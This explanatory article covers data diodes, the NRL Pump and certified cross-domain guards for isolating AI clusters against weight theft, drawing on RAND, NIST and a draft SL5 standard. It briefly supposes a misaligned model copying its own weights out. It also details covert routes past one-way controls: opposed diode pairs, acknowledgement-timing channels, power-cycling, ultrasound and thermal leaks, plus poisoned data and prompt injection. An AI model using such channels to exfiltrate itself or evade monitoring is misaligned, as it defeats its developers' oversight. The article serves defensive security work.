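# Data diodes and cross-domain solutions for isolated AI clusters

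## Why would an isolated AI cluster need any connection to the outside?

A data diode is a device whose hardware carries data in only one direction. A cross-domain solution (CDS) is an assured system, usually assessed by a government authority, that inspects and controls transfers between networks with different levels of trust. Governments, armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure use both to move data into and out of otherwise isolated networks. Security researchers now propose comparable isolation for the clusters (large groups of linked computers) on which AI companies train and run their most capable models. The owner of such a cluster has to keep thieves out while still being able to use it.

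A thief would most want the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, built its study of AI theft around weights because they combine the results of nearly everything expensive about a model, including the computing, the training data and the improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids those costs but still needs enough computing power to run the model, which is cheap by comparison, and knowledge of its architecture, the structure fixed before training starts. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and perhaps possible to infer from them.

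In government computing, a security domain is a set of systems under one security policy and one level of trust. The more protected of two domains is called the high side and the less protected one the low side, so an isolated AI cluster is a high side. Data enter the cluster by the inward path and leave by the outward path. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between two domains, although people can still carry disks across it.

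An AI cluster can be cut off from the outside almost completely. RAND described one version, in which engineers work freely with the weights and run any code they like, inside a room whose computers have no outside connection and from which no electronic storage may leave. RAND considered this promising for the most flexible kinds of research, but costly and hard to scale. Even that room needs software updates and training data gathered elsewhere, and results that never leave it are useful only to the people inside.

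Ordinary AI data centers are much more connected than such a room. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a public draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes storage systems that take in outside data for both training and inference (running a trained model) and that may share models and tokens with outside parties. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Some applications also fetch company documents or query live databases before the model answers. Strict isolation would cut all of these flows, so anyone who wants it has to decide which to restore and by what route.

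### The attacker at the top of RAND's scale

How much inconvenience is worth accepting depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions of the classes in full.

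| Class | Effort roughly comparable to | Budget up to | Typical attackers | Level meant to resist it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with access | $1 million | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
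| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, with state resources | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | SL5 |

An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. RAND estimated that a top cyber power could mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful that such a state cares about most. RAND therefore hedges its definition of SL5, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations.

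RAND based the levels on expert judgement, drawn largely from interviews with about 30 specialists. Some of them thought the measures listed for SL3 would suffice against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. There is no track record of defended AI clusters to settle the disagreement, so SL5 is better read as a design target than as a measured degree of safety.

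For SL5, RAND asked for weights to sit on a completely isolated network, with transfer rules strict enough that even people with approved access could not take large amounts of data out of the room. It made an exception for models serving customers, because it saw no finished way to serve them at SL5, and it called for research on the problem. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

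Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addressed a narrower case, facilities that only run trained models. Its design is built to SL5 and uses data diodes, strict partitioning and formally verified protocols (protocols whose properties engineers have proved mathematically). RAND holds that operators could build these facilities now from proven technology, but concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so its claim rests on an architecture, not an operating facility. Isolating a research cluster is harder because the software changes constantly.

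### Two boundaries in the draft SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) address that harder case in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They mainly have in mind a laboratory close to fully automating its AI research. They argue that, at that stage, a model's economic value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from serving customers.

The document is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) that no developer has to comply with, although its title calls it a "Standard". It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project inside a US nonprofit. According to the project's page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group aims to give US laboratories the option of reaching SL5, and of activating it within three to six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for contributions,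 but caution that being named does not imply endorsement of the whole document. The draft covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as buildings and hardware. Official guidance is at an earlier stage. Guo and Tomlinson offer their analysis as groundwork for guidelines that NIST has yet to write.

The draft describes one network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to external networks and contains nothing that the public can reach. It may cover several sites, including remote offices, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Most research and development takes place on this network. Staff work on it, and it runs models that the developer judges to be lower-risk. It also runs experiments that AI models write and execute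 themselves, in confined environments with limited privileges.

Inside the SL5 Network lie the Weight Enclaves, subnetworks that hold every system with direct access to the protected weights. Four kinds of work happen there:

- training
- inference
- fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a purpose
- mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations

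An enclave runs only software that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network connection to other enclaves. Transfers too large for its outward path must travel on encrypted physical media.

This gives two boundaries. At the outer one, the SL5 Network is the high side and the rest of the world is the low side. At the inner one, a Weight Enclave is the high side and the SL5 Network, which is already better protected than most corporate systems, is the low side. An outside thief has to get the weights across both boundaries. An insider who works in the SL5 Network is already inside the outer boundary, but still has to get a copy of the weights out through it.

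Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped, but they use the term more loosely than it is used above, because data cross both the inner and outer boundaries. The inner boundary is a heavily controlled connection, intended to let through new code and requests to the model while stopping the weights. Hardware limits the speed of its outward path. The outer boundary is closer to a true air gap, but outside data still cross it after waiting in a physically separate staging area until screening clears them.

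One of the draft's examples shows why data must cross the enclave's boundary. A powerful model in the enclave devises a research experiment and sends a high-level plan to less capable models in the wider SL5 Network, which turn it into code and run it. The findings have to go back in if the powerful model is to learn from the experiment. Each cycle of automated research therefore sends data across the inner boundary in both directions, and the cycle may repeat many times a day.

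### What each direction puts at risk

Data entering the high side can damage its integrity (the assurance that systems and information are what their owner intended), while data leaving it can breach its confidentiality.

Data entering an AI cluster can carry threats beyond ordinary malware. Training data may contain poisoned examples that plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a later input triggers. A prompt may carry instructions that override a model's restrictions, and code from outside may contain text aimed at the AI systems that review it. Thiergart and colleagues treat such content much like malicious code and require screening for it, but they acknowledge that the best available detection does not stop a sophisticated adversary. Content that gets through could sabotage research even if no data leaves the cluster.

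Model weights are the most obvious asset that could leak out, but the draft also lists research software and model outputs among the assets to protect. Outputs matter because a rival can use them to distill a model, which means training an imitation on its answers. A misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from its developers' intentions, might also try to copy itself out. The draft classes this as a distinct form of insider threat, but version 0.1 contains no measures specific to it because the defences would overlap substantially with those against states.

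The worst attacks use both directions. An attacker on the low side sends malicious software to the high side, the software finds a secret, and the secret leaves by the return path. A data diode pointing inward blocks the last step, because the software can still arrive and run but cannot send anything back through the diode. A diode pointing outward prevents an attacker from sending anything to the high side through it, but does not stop secrets from leaving.

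A developer could make theft over the network very hard by installing inward diodes and no outward path. The cluster would then take in data and code and train a model that nobody outside could query or measure. Researchers need results from the cluster, so it must have at least one outward path, and the developer has to decide what that path can carry. One option is to inspect the traffic with a cross-domain solution. The other is to limit the traffic's volume, which might work because the weights are so large.

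### A terabyte of weights, a few kilobytes of text

The calculations that follow assume a model with 1 trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in 8 bits. Such a model occupies 1 terabyte, or 8 terabits. This size is realistic. RAND wrote in 2024 that some frontier models had already reached 1 terabyte or more, and it cited an estimate in the terabytes for GPT-4. That estimate comes from a podcast interview with the engineer George Hotz, not from OpenAI, so it supports little more than the order of magnitude. RAND also expected models to grow. A larger model would take longer to steal, so 1 terabyte is a fairly cautious assumption for a defence that relies on the model's size.

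Storage makers measure in bytes, whereas network engineers usually measure in bits per second, and confusing the two makes transfer time estimates wrong by a factor of eight. The example model takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes, to cross a link of 1 gigabit per second. At 1 gigabyte per second, it takes under 17 minutes. A link of 100 gigabits per second, which is ordinary inside a data center, moves it in 80 seconds.

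The outputs people need from the model are often far smaller than its weights. A page of 500 English words is about 3,000 characters, which plain text stores in 3 kilobytes, or 24 kilobits. The weights are as large as some 330 million such pages. Over a slow link of 1 megabit per second, sending a page takes a fortieth of a second, while sending the weights takes about 93 days without interruption. Many research outputs are small, such as a test score, the error rate of a training run, or a plan for an experiment. A connection could be fast enough for all of these and still far too slow for someone to steal the weights quickly.

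Thiergart and colleagues base their outbound cap, a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data may leave an enclave, on this asymmetry. They say the protected models must be substantially larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that a developer needs other controls where this isn't the case. To reduce outbound data, they suggest moving systems that consume large volumes of it inside the enclave. Software there can also combine results before sending them, or send a model's answer without its intermediate reasoning.

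The condition is easy to meet for one answer but harder for a whole service. If a hundred million users each received three or four pages, the total output would be as large as the weights. Some research products are also large. A checkpoint, the saved state of a model partway through training, includes a full set of weights. A thief also may not need the full terabyte, since compressed models still work tolerably well. RAND advised defenders to assume theft at 4 bits per weight, which shrinks the example model to 500 gigabytes, and to allow a wide margin beyond that.

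A model's size does not protect the ideas behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied these algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, and found that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one. The insights are worth stealing because such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An outward connection that would take years to send a terabyte could send a written description of a new training method in well under a second.

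## How does a data diode enforce one-way flow, and what does it leave open?

An ordinary fibre link has two fibres, one for each direction, and a transceiver at each end that combines a light source with a light sensor. An optical data diode uses only one fibre. Light could travel either way along it, so the protection comes from the parts at its ends. The sending side has a light source, while the receiving side has a working sensor but no working light source. Malware that takes over every computer on the receiving side therefore has no way to send light back.

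The component that enforces one-way flow can be very simple. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes a diode from the Dutch company Fox Crypto that contains no software, firmware or memory. It has no settings, so an attacker has nothing to reconfigure. A working product also needs a computer on each side of the diode, and those computers run a lot of software.

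### A file's route across the boundary

Suppose a developer wants to send a software update into an isolated cluster through an inward diode. Products differ in the details, but the file goes through roughly these steps:

1. A server on the low side uploads the file to a sending proxy, a computer that stands in for the real destination. The two exchange messages in both directions, as in any upload.
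2. Software on the sending proxy cuts the file into blocks and wraps each block in a frame, a short unit of data addressed to the hardware on the far side.
3. A transmitter turns the frames into pulses of light. Nothing on this side can receive light from the far side.
4. A single fibre carries the pulses across the boundary.
5. A receiver on the high side turns the pulses back into electrical signals. It has no means of sending light into the fibre.
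6. A receiving proxy puts the blocks back together and delivers the file to a server in the cluster over a new two-way connection.

The cutting and rebuilding follow a US patent, *Hardware-Enforced One-Way Information Flow Control Device* (Menoher, 2021). For the light source and sensor, the security company OPSWAT modifies standard plug-in transceivers, disabling reception on the sending side and transmission on the receiving side (Fernández Otero, 2024, *Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode*).

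The Fox diode puts the one-way hardware in a single aluminium box. Light from the sending proxy enters the box, a sensor converts it into an electrical signal, and a second light source converts the signal back into light, which leaves by one fibre. The sending side has two fibres because network equipment there needs a return signal to start the link. The box generates this return signal itself, so the signal carries no data from the far side. According to Ton (2023), in *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10*, the transceiver at the exit includes a receiver, but the manufacturer leaves the receiver's electrical output unconnected.

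Waterfall's *Cross-Domain Solutions*, a guide from a company that sells one-way gateways, warns that some appliances sold as diodes contain ordinary two-way hardware and restrict the flow only in software. Products sold as "unidirectional firewalls" usually restrict only which side may open a connection, after which data flow both ways. Home-made diodes can fail too. If someone cuts the return wires in a network cable, most equipment automatically negotiates a two-way link over the remaining wires. Even if the cable works, a technician may later replace it with a normal one.

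### Why TCP stops at a diode

Most file transfers, web pages and database connections use TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol. Two computers must exchange messages to open a TCP connection. The receiver then acknowledges the data that arrive, and the sender retransmits anything unacknowledged. Through a diode, the first message gets across but the reply cannot, so the connection never opens. UDP, the User Datagram Protocol, needs no replies, so the sender keeps transmitting packets whether or not they arrive.

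The proxies convert between TCP and UDP. In a patent from the diode maker Fend, *One-way data transfer device with onboard system detection*, a processor on the sending side completes the TCP exchange with the data source and converts the data to UDP for the crossing, and a processor on the receiving side converts it back to TCP. Engineers call this a protocol break, because the original connection ends at one proxy and a new one begins at the other. OPSWAT's sending software also strips out network addresses, so that nobody on the receiving network can use them to map the sender's systems. None of this changes the contents of a file, so a malicious program arrives intact unless a separate filter catches it.

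With a diode in place, an acknowledgement confirms only that the file reached the sending proxy, not that it reached the cluster. If a frame is lost during the crossing or the receiving proxy has crashed, the source gets no report of it and may already have deleted its copy. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, called this kind of transfer "blind write-up" and judged it unreliable for that reason. Products compensate with redundancy. OPSWAT offers a second fibre that carries the same data, and other systems send extra packets, computed from the data, that the receiver can use to rebuild lost ones.

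Redundancy does not help with services that work by query and response, such as databases. Waterfall points out that a generic "TCP connector" fails for these because the answer would have to come back through the diode. The usual solution is to copy the service. Software on the low side reads the latest changes from a database and sends them through the diode, and software on the high side applies them to a duplicate that programs there can query normally.

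Copying would work for much of an AI cluster's software supply. The developer could keep a mirror of approved packages inside and refresh it through an inward diode. Fox-IT (2022), which sells the Fox diode, lists Linux repository updates among the diode's supported uses. An engineer inside who needed a package missing from the mirror would have to send the request out some other way. Copying doesn't help outside users of a model, because each prompt needs its own answer, which has to leave the cluster.

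### Which way the diode points

The same diode can be installed in either direction, and Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh describe both uses of the Fox diode. The direction determines whether it stops data from leaving the protected network or from entering it.

| | Diode pointing into the cluster | Diode pointing out of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Data it would carry | Code, training data, software updates | Test scores, logs, model outputs |
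| What it blocks | Weights, or anything else, leaving through it | Malware and commands entering through it |
| What can still get through | Malware, poisoned data, hostile prompts | Weights and research secrets |
| Established use | Feeding internet data and intercepted traffic into protected networks | Sending live readings from industrial plants to people who monitor them |

Industrial operators point diodes outward to prevent sabotage, so that nobody in the monitoring office, or on the internet beyond it, can change how the plant runs. The readings they send out may be of little value to a thief. An AI developer would be sending data out of a network that holds extremely valuable model weights, so the long use of outward diodes in industry is weak evidence that they would protect those weights. The faster version of the Fox diode runs at 10 gigabits per second. Pointed outward and working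 as designed, it could carry the whole example model out in 800 seconds.

### Two opposed diodes make a loop

A cluster that takes in code and returns results needs data to flow both ways. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's information security manual, notes that diodes force incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths. This makes it much harder for an attacker to use one path both to break in and to carry off information. If the same boundary has two diodes facing opposite ways, though, an attacker can break in through one path and send information out through the other.

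Malware that got in through the inward diode can send part of the weights out through the outward one. The attacker collects it on the low side, sees what worked, and sends new instructions through the inward diode. This gives the attacker two-way communication with a program inside the cluster, even though neither diode has failed. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh exclude this arrangement from their security claim by assuming that every diode between the two networks points the same way. If a developer installed two certified diodes in opposite directions, the certificate would not apply to the pair.

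The filter on each path distinguishes such a pair of one-way devices from an ordinary cable. One of Menoher's drawings shows two one-way devices between a confidential network and a public one. Software scans for malware on one path and checks on the other that the data carry a signature approving their release. Waterfall describes a stricter outward path for a military headquarters that orders supplies from civilian firms. Software first checks that each order is a small text file in a fixed format. A person then reads the order on a screen and approves it before it goes to the one-way gateway. This might work for a few hundred orders a day, the scale Waterfall assumes, but it would be very slow for a research cluster producing results around the clock.

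The diodes still help, because nobody on the low side can tamper with the outward filter through the outward diode. An attacker there has to get past the inward filter first and attack from inside. After that, the safety of the weights depends on how well the outward filter can recognise stolen data among legitimate results. GCSB also advises agencies to monitor how much data crosses a diode, since a sudden change may be a sign of an attack. Monitoring should reveal a terabyte leaving quickly, but it would be much less useful against a thief who takes a little each day within the normal range.

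### The Pump: acknowledgements with random delays

Kang and Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory designed a device called the Pump to make transfers from low to high reliable without giving up confidentiality. It lets acknowledgements return to the low side but makes their timing a poor way to leak information.

The timing of an acknowledgement can leak information even if the acknowledgement itself contains none. Suppose an attacker has planted a malicious program on each side. The high-side program acknowledges a message after one millisecond to signal a 0 and after two milliseconds to signal a 1, and the low-side program measures the delays. This is a covert channel, a way to pass information through something not meant to carry it.

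The capacity of such a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information. Every sequence of signals ends in a delay of either one or two milliseconds, so the number of different sequences that fit into *t* milliseconds is N(t) = N(t−1) + N(t−2), the rule for the Fibonacci numbers. This number grows by a factor of (1+√5)/2 per millisecond, and the base-2 logarithm of that factor is the capacity, about 0.69 bits per millisecond or 690 bits per second. Adding longer delays (three milliseconds, four and so on) raises the capacity, but never above one bit per millisecond. In general, if the fastest acknowledgement takes a time T, the capacity is at most one bit per T.

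Sending every acknowledgement after the same fixed interval would close the channel, but the interval would have to be at least as long as the slowest response, which would slow all traffic.

The Pump instead sits between the two sides and has a buffer that holds *n* messages. It stores each message from the low side, acknowledges it, and delivers it to the high side separately. While the buffer has room, the high side does not control when the low side gets its acknowledgement. When the buffer is full, the Pump cannot accept another message until the high side takes one, so a malicious program on the high side regains control of the timing. That program can fill the buffer deliberately by responding slowly.

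To prevent this, the Pump keeps a running average of the high side's recent response times and adds a random delay to each acknowledgement, so that the low side's average wait matches that average. If the high side slows down, the low side soon has to as well, and the buffer is less likely to fill. The randomness also makes individual signals harder to detect. Kang and Moskowitz took the delays from an exponential distribution because it has no maximum. If there were a maximum, the malicious program could hold back an acknowledgement for longer than that, and the low side could be certain that the delay was deliberate.

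They estimated that these measures reduce the worst-case capacity to 1/(nT), provided that the running average covers at least *n* messages. If the fastest acknowledgement takes one millisecond, a buffer of 100 messages lowers that capacity from 1,000 bits per second to 10.

Their bound rests partly on judgement. They worked through three attack strategies, and for one, in which the high side signals by shifting the average itself, they said only that "we feel" the bound still holds. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2012) later modelled the Pump as a communication channel and derived an upper bound for certain situations. Kang and Moskowitz were among the co-authors, so this was not an independent check.

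The design also went beyond theory. Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, in *The Pump*, recount how the laboratory built the device.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much the Pump slows honest users. Kang and Moskowitz claimed almost no loss of performance when no malicious program is present. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) says the Pump reduces leakage without eliminating it, but criticizes it for delaying honest users. Both can be right, because a single acknowledgement may arrive late even when the buffer has room. Over a long transfer, the high side sets the pace anyway, so the total time need not change much.

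For weights, a leak of 10 bits per second hardly matters, since the example model would take about 25,000 years to get out. On a faster link, where acknowledgements took one microsecond, the same buffer would allow a leak of 10,000 bits per second, and the weights could get out in about 25 years. A larger buffer would lower the rate again.

Short secrets are a more serious problem. At 10 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes about 26 seconds to leak. A thief who had copied one of the encrypted disks used for large transfers might need only the key to read it. Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is not a sufficient measure of the threat.

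The Pump also lacks the diode's main advantage, which is having no return path to abuse. Its owner has to trust its software to return only acknowledgements. For sending data into a cluster that holds weights, a diode with enough redundancy looks like the safer choice.

### What an EAL7+ certificate proves

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The maker lists its claims in a Security Target, and an independent laboratory checks them. The Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how rigorous the check was, not how much the maker claimed, so a product can reach the top level with one narrow claim. According to Waterfall, most diode makers claim only that their hardware is one-way.

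The Fox diode is certified at EAL7+, which means EAL7 with some additional requirements. The certified claim is that information may flow only from the sending side to the receiving side. EAL7 requires a formal model of that policy, a formal presentation of the high-level design, and independent testing. Ton reports that the laboratory, Riscure, spent all ten days of its testing trying to disturb the device. The evaluators measured how much a signal arriving at the exit weakened before it reached the power connections, and they confirmed that no signal from the receiving network could reach the other interfaces. Ten days is not long, but the device has no software and only three ports, so there is relatively little to test.

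This is strong evidence for the one-way claim. It has less official standing abroad, because the international arrangement for recognising Common Criteria certificates covers assurance only up to EAL2. Many governments buy diodes for classified networks only from domestic suppliers anyway, which Waterfall gives as one reason there are more than 100 diode vendors.

The certificate does not cover the content of the data, since the Fox diode passes on everything it receives without interpreting it. It also covers only the hardware unit, not the proxy servers and software that Fox-IT sells with it. Arbit, which also makes an EAL7+ diode, states that its certificate applies to the evaluated hardware platform. OPSWAT had some of its transfer software evaluated at EAL4 with additions. According to Fernández Otero, that evaluation excluded the web interface and command line that administrators use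 to configure the product, as well as the connectors that handle particular protocols.

Administration can create a path around the diode. If one management network reaches both proxies, data can travel over it in either direction. Fend's patent allows for a wired or wireless connection to a phone for setup, and for a cloud service that collects usage data from the device. Such features may be harmless in a building's cooling system, but at the edge of an AI cluster the developer would need to administer each side separately, because the certified claim assumes that diodes are the only connection between the two networks.

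The diode's power supply is a less obvious path for sending data backward. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh require a supply that nobody on the receiving network can control. If malware on that network could switch the diode off and on, equipment on the sending side would detect the diode's return light disappearing and reappearing, and the malware could encode a message in this pattern. One switch per second would be far too slow to send the weights, but it could send a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes.

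The evaluations also assume good physical security. Ton calls the Fox diode "critically dependent" on its operating environment and on a secure delivery process, since someone who can open or replace the box can defeat it. OPSWAT's Security Target assumes that staff with authorised access to the appliances will not act maliciously. That assumption is weak against the most capable states, which may recruit or plant insiders, so a developer would have to add locks, surveillance and rules that require two people to be present.

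Even with all of these measures, computers on the two sides can signal to each other without using the diode. Waterfall gives the example of malware that makes one computer's speakers emit ultrasound for another's microphone, at up to 20 kilobits per second. At that rate, sending a page of text takes just over a second, and sending the example model takes almost 13 years. Data center servers usually have no speakers or microphones, but they have temperature sensors, and a processor under heavy load can warm another server in the same rack enough to send a much slower signal. Waterfall recommends separate power wiring and physical distance, ideally separate buildings. A diode built around an optical fibre makes the distance fairly easy to arrange, because the two proxies do not have to share a rack or even a room, but the developer would then have to protect the fibre along its whole length.

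## What does a certified cross-domain solution inspect?

A diode passes on whatever it receives, so filters are needed to block data that should not cross. A cross-domain solution (CDS) combines these filters and, usually, one-way hardware in a single assessed system. Its traditional customers move military messages, office documents and images between classified networks. An AI developer would need it to check training metrics, software and large arrays of numbers, and filters designed for documents may not suit these types of data.

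### Access, transfer and multilevel solutions

An access solution lets one person see several networks from one desk. It sends keystrokes and mouse movements to a computer on the low side and returns a picture of that computer's screen, but no files cross. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a briefing on US Defense Department practice, reports that this type has the most units in service. An engineer inside an AI cluster could use one to read public research papers on an outside machine without bringing the files in.

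Viewing the high side from a low-side computer is much riskier. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) warns that the low-side computer could capture what appears on its screen and inject commands. The guide rules this out for classified systems when the viewing device is untrusted.

A multilevel solution keeps data of different sensitivity in one system, labels every item, and shows each user only the items that user is allowed to see. Australia had authorised none when the centre last updated its guide in October 2021. A multilevel solution would be an odd choice for protecting weights, because the weights and the releasable results would share a system, separated by little more than software.

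A transfer solution moves files and messages between networks, which an AI cluster needs for its code and results. A two-way version commonly uses two diodes pointing in opposite directions, with filters chosen for each direction. A component called the guard inspects the content. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that a product sold as a guard may lack some of the protections that a full cross-domain solution needs.

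### One report on its way out

Suppose a researcher wants to send a ten-page evaluation report, a Word document with a chart and an embedded spreadsheet, from a Weight Enclave to colleagues on the wider network. Products differ, but the Australian guide and NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of controls used across the US government, describe much the same inspection steps.

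The guard first authenticates the sender and accepts the file. The sender's connection ends at the guard, a protocol break like the one a diode's proxy makes. If the file is encrypted, the guard has to decrypt it or refuse it. NIST extends this rule to any encoded data that the filters do not recognise.

Next, the guard identifies the file's type. A .docx extension doesn't prove that a file is a Word document, so the guard compares the content with the format's specification. A Word document is a compressed archive of smaller files, and the guard unpacks it and sends each part to a filter for its type. The chart goes to an image filter. The spreadsheet is another archive, so the guard unpacks that as well. Engineers call this recursive decomposition. Because archives can contain further archives, NIST wants nesting limited to the depth that the inspection tools can handle.

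The guard then removes anything that could run, such as a macro (a small program stored in a document), whether or not it looks malicious. In content disarm and reconstruction, software discards every element that breaks the format's rules and builds a clean file from the rest. It may also convert the chart to another image format, which preserves the picture but changes the underlying bits, where a program or message might be hidden. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers this conversion more effective than trying to detect malware. NIST counts it among the most effective defences against both attacks and large classes of data theft.

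The guard then examines the text. It searches for forbidden words, such as the code name of an unreleased model, and reads the document's label to check that the destination may receive material at that level. Both checks catch honest mistakes well, but an insider can avoid the words and choose a false label. The Australian Cyber Security Centre states that word lists alone will not stop deliberate theft.

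When automatic rules cannot determine whether the report may leave, a person decides. The reviewer has to know the subject well enough to make that judgment, and needs software that reveals hidden content, because people are bad at finding it unaided. Reviewers also become less reliable as the material gets longer or arrives more often.

After approval, a separate process passes the rebuilt file to the one-way path. NIST wants this process to be as simple as possible. It only confirms that the file has passed the required filters before sending it. A file that fails a check stays behind. The guard logs what each filter did so investigators can work out why a file got through. It also raises an alarm or blocks the traffic if the volume exceeds a set limit.

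A document travelling into the enclave would meet a different arrangement of filters, with more emphasis on malware and less on secrets.

### Raise the Bar

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the requirements for the government's cross-domain solutions. *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the NSA office's public page, describes Raise the Bar as a strategy for improving their design, assessment and use. The NSA first published the strategy in 2018, according to the software company Green Hills Software. In January 2022 the White House ordered agencies to report their progress towards compliance and any funding gaps hindering it, which suggests that some systems in use did not yet comply.

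Adam notes that the agency updates the requirements every year and that they apply to every CDS the US government operates and to those developed for sale to foreign militaries. They don't appear to cover a private company guarding its own weights, so such a company would adopt them only by choice or under a contract.

Suppliers summarize the design principles as RAIN (redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable). Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* explains the acronym. The public NIST catalogue includes official wording for all four principles. One control requires "redundant and independent filtering mechanisms for each data type". Another requires a linear pipeline because it makes filters "non-bypassable and always invoked".

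Redundancy means more than one filter checks each type of data, so a single faulty filter does not let harmful data across the boundary. Independence means those filters do not share code. NIST gives the example of two filters for JPEG images that use libraries from different vendors. If both used the same library, a malformed image that got past one would probably get past the other.

"Always invoked" means that no file skips a filter, regardless of who sent it or how busy the system is. "Non-bypassable" means that no route leads around the filters. To achieve both, the designer puts the filters in a single line, and the operating system enforces their order with access rules that the filters cannot change. Documents that need unpacking do not fit a simple line, so an orchestration engine selects the next filter and confirms that each one ran in the right order and finished without an error.

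Independently written software for reading AI data could be hard to obtain. Many organisations have written software to read JPEG, which is decades old, but a recent format for storing arrays of numbers may have only one widely used library. A developer would then have to commission a second library, written without copying the first.

In *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, Owl Cyber Defense welcomed the new rules but expected them to affect cost and performance and to drive some vendors out of the market.

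### The test laboratory and the Baseline List

A US defence organisation may deploy only a CDS that is on the Baseline List, the NSA office's list of approved products. To be listed, a new product has to pass a lab-based security assessment, which Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization* describes from a maker's side. The maker maps the design against the requirements in a large set of documents, and the NSA office reviews them. An approved laboratory then tests the device for six to nine months and tries to break into it as part of the testing.

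The laboratory's work leads to a technical risk rating. Officials weigh this rating alongside the risks from the data and from the partner on the other side. A second assessment follows at the customer's site, with the device connected to the real systems. A named official formally accepts the remaining risk, and this approval usually covers only that type of installation.

A listed product has therefore met the requirements in a laboratory, but its filters may not suit a new owner's data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise warns that the risk assessment for one CDS does not automatically apply to another. The term "cross-domain" does not even guarantee that a product is listed, since OPSWAT advertises cross-domain products for transfers that do not require a listed one.

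X-ARBITOR, a transfer solution from the US Air Force, is on the list. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's announcement of the listing, *X-ARBITOR*, the laboratory assessment took months, and the product's design became one of a limited number of patterns that Raise the Bar accepts. The developers had more than 25 years of experience with an earlier guard.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's fact sheet *X-ARBITOR* (2021) describes an orchestration engine that can control flows among up to 22 security domains. The engine takes complex files apart recursively. Its filtering policies are cryptographically signed, so an intruder should not be able to alter them unnoticed. It handles structured XML messages, Microsoft Office files and PDFs, and supports human review.

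The most useful feature for an AI developer is probably that engineers can add new file formats without writing new filter code. They describe a format in DFDL (Data Format Description Language), which specifies how a file's contents are laid out, and a general-purpose filter checks files against that description.

Changing a guard is slow because software changes have to go back through laboratory testing. Adam estimates that building a new CDS takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, but he expects that most buyers can use an existing product, perhaps with new rule sets or schemas. He lists rule-set testing as a separate type of test, so a new DFDL description might get approval faster than new code. Any outside approval could still be too slow for a research team that changes its log format every few weeks. Such a team might do better to settle on a few fixed formats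 and make its software conform to them.

### Metrics, code and tensors at the filter

Confidence in a guard falls as the data it inspects become more complex. NIST therefore asks for "fully enumerated formats", in which rules restrict both structure and content. Some AI files fit that description much better than others.

| Material | Main direction | What a guard can check | What it cannot judge |
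|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics in a fixed schema | Out | Every field, type and range | Whether the numbers are true |
| Source code | In | Grammar, text encoding, signature | What the program will do in every case |
| Container images | In | Archive structure, file list, signatures | What the compiled programs inside will do |
| Parquet files | In | Layout, column types, text encoding | Whether the contents are harmful |
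| Tensors | Both | Shape, number type, exact length | What the numbers represent |

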